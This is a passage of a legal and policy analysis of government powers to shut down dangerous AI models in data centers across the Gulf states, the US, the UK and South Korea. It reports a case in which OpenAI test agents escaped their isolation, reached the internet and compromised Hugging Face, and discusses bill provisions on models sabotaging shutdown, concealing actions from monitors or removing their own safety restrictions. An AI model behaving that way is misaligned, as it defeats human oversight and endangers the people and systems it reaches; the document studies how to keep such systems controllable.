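By March 3, AWS had confirmed that drones directly struck two of its UAE sites and that another strike damaged infrastructure in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In September, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It had "notified the relevant authorities" in the UAE, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), but did not name them or say what they required. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain is known to have published an order to AWS or its customers.

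### Martial law in the Emirates

*The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, the UAE government's official English text, allows constitutional provisions to be suspended only under martial law. The President proposes martial law, the Cabinet approves it, and the Federal Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, must ratify it. At least five rulers have to agree, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The council can let the President and Cabinet issue other urgent decrees in its absence, but it cannot delegate the decision on martial law.

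The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* (2009) sets four triggers:

- war, armed aggression, or signs that either is coming;
- turmoil at home or abroad that could seriously affect the country's security, politics or economy;
- a public disaster or an epidemic;
- a need to protect the armed forces, their supplies or their operations.

The Iranian strikes would have met the first condition. A model that disabled hospitals across the country would probably count as a public disaster, but one that only alarmed its testers would not.

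The decree names a military or civilian executive authority, which acts by declaration or written order. The authority can temporarily seize any company, building or movable item, order people to do or not do particular things, and impose any measure it considers appropriate for public security. Officials could therefore order the developer to stop its model, order the data center's engineers to cut the power, or send soldiers to take over the data halls. Hardly any American or European law covers all three without a strained reading. Under the decree, owners and people under orders have a right to compensation.

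The current version also requires private companies to carry out the authority's orders, whatever their usual business. An earlier version, the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 concerning Martial Law* (2009), has no such clause. The UAE government's *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي رقم (5) لسنة 2015* (2015), an amending decree, probably added it. The penalties of up to two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000) are small for a large company, but those enforcing an order may use force.

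Martial law in the UAE lasts six months at most, though a new decree can renew it. The country is not publicly known to have declared it, even after the March strikes.

A separate mobilisation bill would let the state take over property and factories if the country came under military attack, according to *If the UAE came under attack* in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The National Emergency, Crisis and Disasters Management Authority, which the federation set up in 2011, would be involved in any such action, but it mostly plans and coordinates other bodies.

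The rulers could also write a new law, which would be quicker. If the Supreme Council is in recess and the matter is urgent, the President and Cabinet can issue a decree with the force of law and submit it to the council within a week. The decree must still follow the constitution, which allows the state to take private property only in the public interest and for fair compensation, and to confiscate it only by court judgment. A temporary order to stop a model would probably not conflict with either rule.

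### Owning the building, the power and the network

Emirati officials would usually not need emergency powers to shut down an AI data center. The country's largest AI project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), G42, a state-backed technology group, is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42's chairman has been Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the country's national security adviser and the President's brother. If he decided as security adviser that a tenant's model was dangerous, he could raise the matter within G42 as its chairman.

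The UAE state also controls the electricity supply. State-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, and two state-controlled companies, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. Companies cannot yet contract directly with a private generator, so a tenant has no independent supplier. The utility could cut the grid supply and the operator could turn off the generators. In Texas, the utility and the operator are separate firms, and neither answers to the officials who want the model shut down.

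Two companies, e& and du, carry nearly all of the UAE's internet traffic. The federal government's investment fund owns 60 percent of e& and about half of du, and the telecoms regulator can suspend their licences or tell them to block a service. Two instructions might be enough to isolate a data center in Abu Dhabi, while isolating one in Frankfurt would mean reaching many carriers.

Foreigners can own land in Abu Dhabi only in designated investment zones, so a foreign developer usually depends on a lease from a local landlord. It also needs a trade licence, normally renewed every year, to do business there. Suspending that licence, a step with no real equivalent in Frankfurt, would make all of the developer's local business unlawful but would not itself turn off the machines.

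The UAE Cabinet created a Cybersecurity Council in 2020 to set policy, but no published law clearly lets the council close a private site. Prosecutors are better placed to act because hacking a hospital is a crime and they can issue search and seizure warrants without a judge. They could have police seize the processors as evidence without claiming an emergency.

### What the financial free zones change

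Most of the UAE's dozens of free zones offer easier foreign ownership and customs relief. Two of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own civil and commercial laws, largely English in style, and their own English-language courts. The constitution lets federal law decide how far such zones are exempt from ordinary federal legislation, and federal law exempts them from its civil and commercial rules. Federal criminal law still applies there, including the rules on cybercrime and money laundering, and so does martial law if a decree covers the area.

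The exemptions also depend on location. Abu Dhabi Global Market covers two islands in the city, and the AI campus is outside it. A developer might register its subsidiary in the zone and sign a lease under English law that sends disputes to the zone's courts. That would help it claim money from the operator, but it would not stop police or the utility from acting at the data center.

English law might protect the operator. In *Czarnikow v. Rolimpex* (1978), a Polish state trading company failed to deliver sugar to English buyers after the Polish government banned exports. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the company rely on a contract clause excusing delays caused by government intervention, because the company was legally separate from the government and had not arranged the ban. An Abu Dhabi operator with a similar clause would probably owe nothing for switching off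 a tenant on government orders. If the tenant could show that the operator had asked for the order, the defence would be much weaker.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992), which serves as the kingdom's constitution, gives the King two emergency powers. Article 61 lets him declare a state of emergency, general mobilisation or war. Article 62 lets him take urgent measures, without any such declaration, against a danger that threatens the kingdom's safety or territory, its people's security and interests, or the work of state institutions. If he thinks the measures should continue, he can put them on a lasting legal footing.

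Article 62 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law would easily cover an order to stop a model that was attacking hospitals. The King needs no approval from the cabinet or a council of rulers, the order has no time limit, and the consultative assembly, whose members he appoints, cannot veto it. Article 82 allows parts of the Basic Law to be suspended temporarily in war or an emergency, but not the article that makes the Quran and the Prophet's teachings the source of the state's authority.

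The interior ministry runs civil defence. Two regulators deal with computing:

- The Communications, Space and Technology Commission licenses telecoms companies and registers cloud and data center providers. It can suspend a service or a licence and impose fines of up to 25 million riyals (about $6.7 million).
- The National Cybersecurity Authority, which King Salman created in 2017, reports directly to him and sets binding security rules for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its published rules deal with protecting systems, and do not describe a procedure for shutting one down.

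State ownership would again be the simpler route to a shutdown. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns most of the main telecoms company and the main electricity company. It also backs Humain, the national AI company, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Foreign investors would have an interest in keeping the data centers running, and could perhaps sue under their countries' investment treaties.

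### Data under a foreign country's law

In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow some data in Saudi Arabia to remain under foreign law. It proposes three arrangements:

- In a **private hub**, a foreign government would keep its own data in a site with immunities similar to an embassy's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Estonia has had such a "data embassy" in Luxembourg since it signed an agreement in 2017.
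- In an **extended hub**, a company would run the site under agreements with Saudi Arabia and a foreign state, and that state's law would govern the data.
- In a **virtual hub**, an ordinary provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts would help to carry out orders from that state's courts.

A private hub could be the hardest kind of data center to stop by legal means, since Saudi police would probably need the consent of the foreign government it serves to enter. They could still cut its power from outside. A private AI developer would qualify for a private hub only if it was working for a foreign government.

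The virtual hub is more relevant to a stop order. If a developer's data halls were a virtual hub under American law, a federal judge's order might take effect in Riyadh with a Saudi court's help. No existing arrangement provides for this in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi. But the drafters were mainly concerned with privacy and who can demand customers' files. An order to stop running a model concerns how the machines are used, so a Saudi court could reasonably find that the hub rules do not cover it.

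Public comment on the draft closed in May 2025, and the King is not publicly known to have issued it as law. Bahrain has had a narrower law since 2018, which allows foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers to stay subject to the law of the customers' home country.

### Qatar

The Emir of Qatar can declare martial law by decree in exceptional cases. Article 69 of the constitution, available in CYRILLA, an online collection of laws on digital rights, requires the decree to specify the emergency and the steps for returning to normal. The Emir must notify the Shura Council, the legislature, within 15 days, or at its first meeting if it is not sitting. Martial law must have a limited term, and only the council can extend it. The council's consent is a limited check, because the Emir has appointed all of its members since a referendum in 2024. Under article 70 he can also issue urgent decree-laws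 when the council is not in session.

Qatar has separate regulators for communications and cybersecurity, and the state controls the main telecoms company and the electricity supplier, so the ordinary ways to shut down a data center are much like those in Abu Dhabi.

### Whether rulers can act at once

The evidence that a ruler can stop any activity simply by ordering it is stronger for Saudi Arabia than for the Emirates, although people often assume this is true of all Gulf rulers.

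The clearest Saudi example is from November 4, 2017, when King Salman created an anti-corruption committee under the crown prince. His order let it freeze accounts and seize assets without following existing law, and detentions of princes and businessmen began that night. Taking over companies was slower, and the government reportedly took managerial control of Saudi Binladin Group, the country's largest construction company, about ten weeks later. Five months before the detentions, Saudi Arabia closed Al Jazeera's Riyadh office and withdrew its licence on the day it cut relations with Qatar.

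In the UAE, the best comparison with the developer in the test case is probably Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry. In 2010 the UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted access to encrypted BlackBerry messages that passed through servers abroad, and the company resisted. On August 1 the Emirati regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services on October 11. It called off the ban three days before the deadline, saying that the services now complied with its rules. Saudi Arabia announced a ban on the messaging service in the same week as the UAE, cut the service for a few hours on August 6, then let it continue during talks.

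The Emirati regulator gave ten weeks' notice to a foreign company that would not cooperate. It controlled the local networks and could have acted faster, but the notice was partly a negotiating tactic. The government would have less time to negotiate if an AI model were attacking hospitals. It might still hesitate, because it had many business customers to protect in 2010 and has far more at stake in AI.

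Abu Dhabi's commercial stake in AI may now be the main reason to expect delay in shutting down a model. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and that regional funds are reportedly discussing a share of a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. The government could end up as the landlord, electricity supplier, customer and part-owner of a company whose model it had to stop. Each role would make it easier for the government to switch off the model, but would also give it another reason not to.

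Dispersal could also slow a shutdown. After Iran named Stargate as a target, the UAE began replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The National adds that the plans include underground facilities and duplicated power and cooling. A building designed to survive an attack on its power supply is also harder to shut down from outside, and officials looking for one model would have more places to search. Someone inside could still turn a site off, so the operator's cooperation would matter even more.

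### Courts, compensation and treaties

A developer challenging an Emirati order would have few quick remedies. The constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between individuals and the federation, but a complaint against Abu Dhabi's government would normally go to that emirate's courts. A company cannot ask the Federal Supreme Court directly to strike down a law, though a judge hearing a case can refer the question. An emirate or federal authority can ask the court directly, depending on whose law it is. Courts also generally decline to review "acts of sovereignty", a term governments interpret broadly in security matters.

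Legal remedies are even more limited under martial law. Special courts try people who disobey the executive authority, nobody can appeal their judgments, and they do not hear civil claims. The right to compensation for a seized building remains, but the law does not specify a court or deadline for claiming it. By contrast, the civil defence law gives people 60 days to claim for damage from an operation and gives a committee another 60 days to decide.

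In Saudi Arabia the Board of Grievances, a system of administrative courts, can cancel unlawful official decisions but cannot hear cases about sovereign acts. A royal order under article 62 would almost certainly count as a sovereign act. The Basic Law requires fair compensation when the state takes property in the public interest, though the developer might struggle to find a court to decide the amount.

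An American company would also lack the usual recourse to an international tribunal in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, because the United States has no investment treaty with them. It does have one with Bahrain. Germany has a treaty with the UAE, so if the developer's German subsidiary held the Abu Dhabi lease, it could seek compensation from a tribunal. The tribunal would probably accept a short shutdown for public safety, and a case usually takes years. The Qatari broadcaster beIN, which Saudi Arabia shut out of its market in 2017, claimed $1 billion under a different investment agreement in 2018. It had no award when the two governments reconciled in January 2021.

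A contract claim against the operator would be more promising, especially if the lease requires arbitration abroad, because courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards. The outcome would depend mainly on whether the lease excuses the operator for obeying its government.

### The Abu Dhabi halls

No American developer is publicly known to occupy the new campus yet. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease, more than a year after announcing its plans. The first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, though The National found it unclear how far work had progressed.

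If the developer in the test case leased halls there and refused to stop its model, Emirati officials would probably start with the operator. They could tell it to disconnect the tenant's halls from the grid and keep the generators off, and a state-backed company would have little reason to refuse. This could be done within an afternoon and leave the other tenants running. If the operator wanted a document for protection under the lease, a prosecutor's seizure warrant would be the quickest, as long as the model's actions looked criminal. Martial law would be unnecessary unless the damage was already nationwide.

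American officials who wanted the same result would have to persuade the Emirati government. Conditions on chip licences give them influence, but neither government has published the full terms of the agreement behind the campus, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a duty to stop a tenant on request. None of these powers would help if the Emiratis thought Washington was exaggerating the danger, because each depends on a Gulf government choosing to use it.

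### The six facts

| | UAE: martial law | UAE: through the operator | Saudi Arabia: article 62 | Qatar: martial law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | The President, with the Cabinet and at least five of the seven rulers; then the authority named in the decree | Possibly nobody; the operator's managers act on an official request | The King | The Emir |
| **What comes first** | War, turmoil, disaster or military need | No legal finding; a warrant requires a suspected crime | A danger to the country, its people or its institutions | An exceptional case, set out in the decree |
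| **Shortest documented time** | No known declaration | Same day, by firefighters after the March strike | Same day for the 2017 anti-corruption order, which was not aimed at computing | No known use against a data center |
| **What, and of whom** | Almost any measure, by anyone in the area covered | Cutting power, cooling or network links to a tenant's halls | Any urgent measure, by anyone in the kingdom | Urgent measures set by decree |
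| **How long** | Six months, renewable | As long as the operator keeps the halls off | No fixed limit | A limited period; the Shura Council must approve an extension |
| **Who reviews** | No appeal from the special courts; compensation by an unspecified route | The courts or arbitrators named in the lease | Probably nobody | The Shura Council, on extension |

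## New laws written to shut down AI systems

Almost every American power that could stop a data center requires some condition other than a dangerous model, such as a shortage, a foreign interest, an export or a failing grid. In 2026, legislators in Washington and London drafted powers without those conditions, which would let a cabinet member act because an AI system had become dangerous. Neither proposal had become law by early December. The American proposal would clearly let officials command the developer but would give them no authority over the data center's operator, which is the company more likely to obey in the test case, while the British proposal would bind the operator.

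### Whom the American bill covers

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- it runs an AI system, or a product built on one, whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices;
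- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so coverage could grow or shrink without another vote in Congress.

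The bill gives officials no authority over data center operators, because they supply power and cooling and do not run AI systems. It also does not cover cloud companies that only rent out machines, though it might cover one that sells access to someone else's model. A laboratory with nothing on the market is not covered either, however capable its models are, because it has no revenue from them.

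The revenue test is also a problem in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, where a mid-sized firm loses control of an adapted frontier model. The firm probably earns far less than $500 million, so officials probably could not send it an order. The model's original developer may earn enough to receive one, but it cannot switch off the adapted copy.

### What has to go wrong first

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

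1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

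Only the clause on unintended conduct requires that anyone has suffered harm. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt if a model had removed its own safety restrictions or gained access to its own weights, which are two of the bill's examples of lost control. Read literally, the definition of lost control is very wide, because AI systems misread instructions every day and a misreading can look like an unintended goal. The bill's examples are more serious than that, and a judge would probably use them as a guide. Even so, the wording gives some support to Thierer's fear that officials would misuse a shutdown power.

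The developer's intentions also matter. The bill would suit a case in which the model in the Texas halls was attacking hospitals against its developer's wishes. If the developer had ordered the attacks, the harm would be intentional, and officials might have to use the hacking laws instead.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because it requires that the incident has already happened. The June order to Anthropic, which followed a report of a way around a model's safeguards, would probably not have met that condition, and neither would an order against a model that had only alarmed its testers.

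### Tests and unreleased models

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. This exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and companies would test less if every discovery exposed them to a shutdown order. But it may also exclude the breach that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. Perez recounts that some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems.

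OpenAI's lawyers would argue that all of this was part of a structured test. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. However, that condition appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology mentions only development cost. A company that sells one large model might therefore have to obey an order about another that it has not released. Congress could settle both questions with a short amendment.

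Even under a better-drafted law, the Department of Homeland Security would not have known at first which company to command. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### How an order would work

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The bill requires no emergency declaration, court approval or warning to the company, so an order could follow within hours of the decision. But officials might learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report it.

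An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could make the company suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from answering requests or shut it down. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Despite Lieu's description of the bill, the text does not require officials to try such steps first, and a Secretary who thought the danger serious enough could order a complete shutdown immediately.

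The list does not mention training. An order to shut down a finished system might stop its developer from training it further, but a company partway through a first training run could argue that it had not yet developed a system to shut down.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Keeping the weights helps investigators and makes a mistaken shutdown reversible. Officials must then check that the company has complied, by inspecting the site if necessary.

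The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It would have a better chance than a company fighting an export letter, because the bill does not stop the court from suspending an order or excuse the department from explaining its reasons. The bill does not include the repair period that Maldonado proposed, an end date for orders or a test for lifting them.

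A company that failed in its ordinary duties, such as maintaining the means of shutdown, would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from its system in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could hold out much longer. The Secretary would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. A suit by the Attorney General would be quicker, but it would put the government back in front of a federal judge, though this time with a statute written for the purpose.

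A company does not violate the section if it corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters presumably had minor faults in mind, but this clause could undermine the rest of the section. If a shutdown mechanism failed when the department ordered its use, the company could claim a month to fix it.

### Objections, replies and prospects

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern that an order would interrupt businesses that have built a model into their operations. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when the department writes its rules. When the department issues an order, only the general requirement that the order be proportionate protects customers.

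Lieu mainly argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Moran answers the charge that the bill is hostile to the industry by saying that AI will keep advancing "and it should", as long as people can still control it. These are reasonable replies to someone who opposes any shutdown power, but they do not address the bill's treatment of tests, its omission of the data center operator or its 30-day excuse.

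In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3, and House Democrats elected him caucus chair nine days later. If the bill does not pass by January 3, it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to bring the bill to a vote in the House, but they would be four short of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

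One rival to the Kill Switch Act, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, audits and incident reports, and as introduced would bar states from adding obligations in those areas. Another, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would pause the training of advanced systems until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would cover training runs and unreleased models, which the Kill Switch Act largely does not cover, but it is a general prohibition and would be much harder to pass.

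### What the President's order leaves out

Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, acknowledges the risks of frontier models and AI agents but gives no one the power to halt them. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing new models, a disclaimer that does not extend to the rest of the order. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which punishes attacks after they happen.

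The disclaimer in section 3(c) covers licences, which a company needs before it acts, but does not mention stop orders, which interrupt something already under way. It also cannot cancel powers that Congress has granted, and the Commerce Department used one of those against Anthropic a week later. A developer would still quote the order in court as evidence that the President did not think he had a general power over models. The order's main weakness for officials is that an executive order cannot create such a power.

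### Britain's last-resort clause

The British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would regulate data centers as essential services for the first time. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, moved the amendment with supporters from several parties. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" of shutdown, but would not create those powers directly. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk.

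This clause would cover the company that the American bill leaves out. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses.

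The clause also has gaps. It covers only AI systems that essential services or a substantial number of people in Britain can use, so it would not cover a model that its developer kept in-house, even if that model attacked a hospital. It makes it an offence to fail to meet the requirements on equipment, communications, exercises and reopening. An operator that had made all the required preparations but then ignored the shutdown order might not commit that offence, and the minister's powers to enter and switch off machines depend on it. The regulations could perhaps deal with this, but Parliament would have to approve the main clause first.

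The Commons debated the amendment and more than a dozen others on June 16, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It evidently did not get into the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" to be used only as a last resort, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. The government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

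That answer is a better objection to closing the whole industry than to closing one data hall. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a more specific criticism from the British cloud industry, which wants the country to rely less on foreign technology. Much of the AI that Britain uses runs on machines abroad, so a power over data centers in London would not affect it.

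In October the government tabled its own clause, which would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the clause, describes it as a broad power to inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Neither article mentions a power to shut AI systems down. The government still planned to pass the bill at the end of November, after an apparently AI-assisted attack on the department that pays benefits and pensions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

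Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give directions to regulated organisations, including large data centers, in the interests of national security. This may amount to a shutdown power, since a minister might direct an operator to isolate or switch off a tenant's hall.

### The power Britain already has

British ministers could also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which comes closer to a general emergency power than anything in American law. It covers events or situations that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, communications or the supply of energy or money. An AI model that was shutting down hospitals, or about to, would qualify.

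The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or destroying property and banning specified activities. On the day they recognised the danger, ministers could order the developer to stop, order the operator to cut the power, or take over the building.

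Ministers can make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 only if the need is urgent, each measure is proportionate, and existing legislation is inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both houses have not approved them. Breaking them carries at most three months in prison or a fine. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down. No government is known to have used this part of the Act, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers asked Parliament for a new law instead.

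A dedicated British shutdown power would therefore do little to speed up the legal process. It would help mainly by making data centers prepare, since a minister could sign regulations in an hour but the shutdown could still be delayed if nobody at the site knew which circuit powered the tenant's machines. It would also cover emergencies that ministers were reluctant to call national.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown request

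South Korea has had a shutdown clause since 2020. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital services, lets the heads of central government agencies and local governments ask a technology's developer or user, or the service provider, for an "emergency shutdown" when it is necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

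The threshold is simple and fairly low. The clause does not require a national emergency, a minimum number of deaths or a company of a particular size. A mayor could use it against a malfunctioning delivery robot. It fits a frontier model less well. Hacking that steals money or secrets does not physically endanger anyone, the building's operator is not clearly among the people an official can ask, and a developer with good lawyers would dispute at length what counts as a legitimate reason. The government is not publicly known to have used the clause against a large AI model.

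### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez surveyed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. None of the seven with binding stopping requirements gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system can resume. The Kill Switch Act covers evidence but not resumption. Anthropic's models came back in stages in the summer of 2026 through an improvised process. A company is more likely to accept a stop order quickly if it knows what would end the order.

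He also studied about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident under a protocol he had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In about four out of five of these (roughly 970), nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, he recorded whether legal authority or technical means were missing. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents.

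The finding on agents casts doubt on whether a statute will be enough, since the Kill Switch Act was written mainly because of agents. But it supports the bill's requirement that companies keep a working means of shutdown, which may matter more than the Secretary's power to order a shutdown.

The true share of dangerous systems that go unstopped is probably lower than four-fifths, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out systems that somebody stopped in time. Public accounts may also omit stops that occurred. Using two language models and a fixed protocol makes the coding less arbitrary, but the models can share mistakes, especially on the speculative question of whether a stop would have been possible. Many of the incidents also involve ordinary software that spread false information or treated people unfairly, so they are a poor guide to a frontier model in a rented data hall.

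### Orders to infrastructure providers

Perez proposes an emergency authority to order a stop "at the infrastructure layer", meaning at the companies that supply what an AI agent needs to run. He would also impose a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt one, and give regulators and independent evaluators a right to obtain the evidence that would justify a stop. He also proposes safeguards in case a stop fails, such as backup arrangements that do not depend on AI.

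The infrastructure order would solve the main problem in the test case, the need for the developer's cooperation, because officials could tell the Texas operator to cut power to the listed halls. If Congress also protected the operator from its tenant's lawsuit, as the Defense Production Act does, the operator would have little reason to wait for a judge. The same authority could cover the mid-sized firm with the adapted model, whatever its revenue.

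A power to shut down infrastructure would also do more damage when officials were wrong than a power over developers. A developer can switch off a single model, while an operator who cuts power stops every program in the data hall. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but may not know which of that customer's programs is the dangerous one. Officials should therefore order the developer to act first and turn to the infrastructure company if the developer hasn't complied within hours, unless the warning would let the developer move the model. A government could also use this power against an unpopular website or newspaper, so the objections to a kill switch apply more strongly to it than to Lieu's bill.

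A shutdown law would still need officials willing to use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked stop button nearby, which anyone could lawfully press, and he died ten days later. Officials with a new shutdown power might also hesitate, because they would have to judge a danger much harder to see.

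### The test case and the six facts

In the test case, the Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary order the American developer to stop its model, provided the company met the revenue test and the model had already done something on the list. If the developer complied, it could stop all three copies with one command. The bill lets officials investigate abroad, subject to applicable law, but does not specify whether an order covers machines there, so the developer could argue that it does not apply to the copies in Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi. If the developer refused outright, officials would have to go to court in Texas and turn to the German and Emirati authorities for the other two sites.

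| | US: AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | UK: last-resort clause (proposal) | UK: Civil Contingencies Act | South Korea: emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of State | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if urgent | The head of a central agency or a local government |
| **What comes first** | A finding that a listed incident has occurred | Regulations, then reasonable grounds to believe an AI-related breach poses a catastrophic risk | A threat of serious damage, urgent need and inadequate existing law | Urgent danger to life or body |
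| **Shortest documented time** | Not in force; hours are plausible | Not in force | No known use; same day is possible | No known use against a large AI model |
| **What, and of whom** | Restricting or shutting down a system, by a large company that offers it | Shutting down a site or an AI system, by the data center operator | Almost any measure, by anyone in the United Kingdom | Stopping a technology or service, by its developer, user or provider |
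| **How long** | No set limit | No set limit; reopening requires a review | 30 days, and seven without Parliament's approval; ministers can make new regulations | No set limit |
| **Who reviews** | The Secretary on request, and the federal appeals court in Washington | The High Court; Parliament receives a report | Parliament and the courts | The Korean courts |
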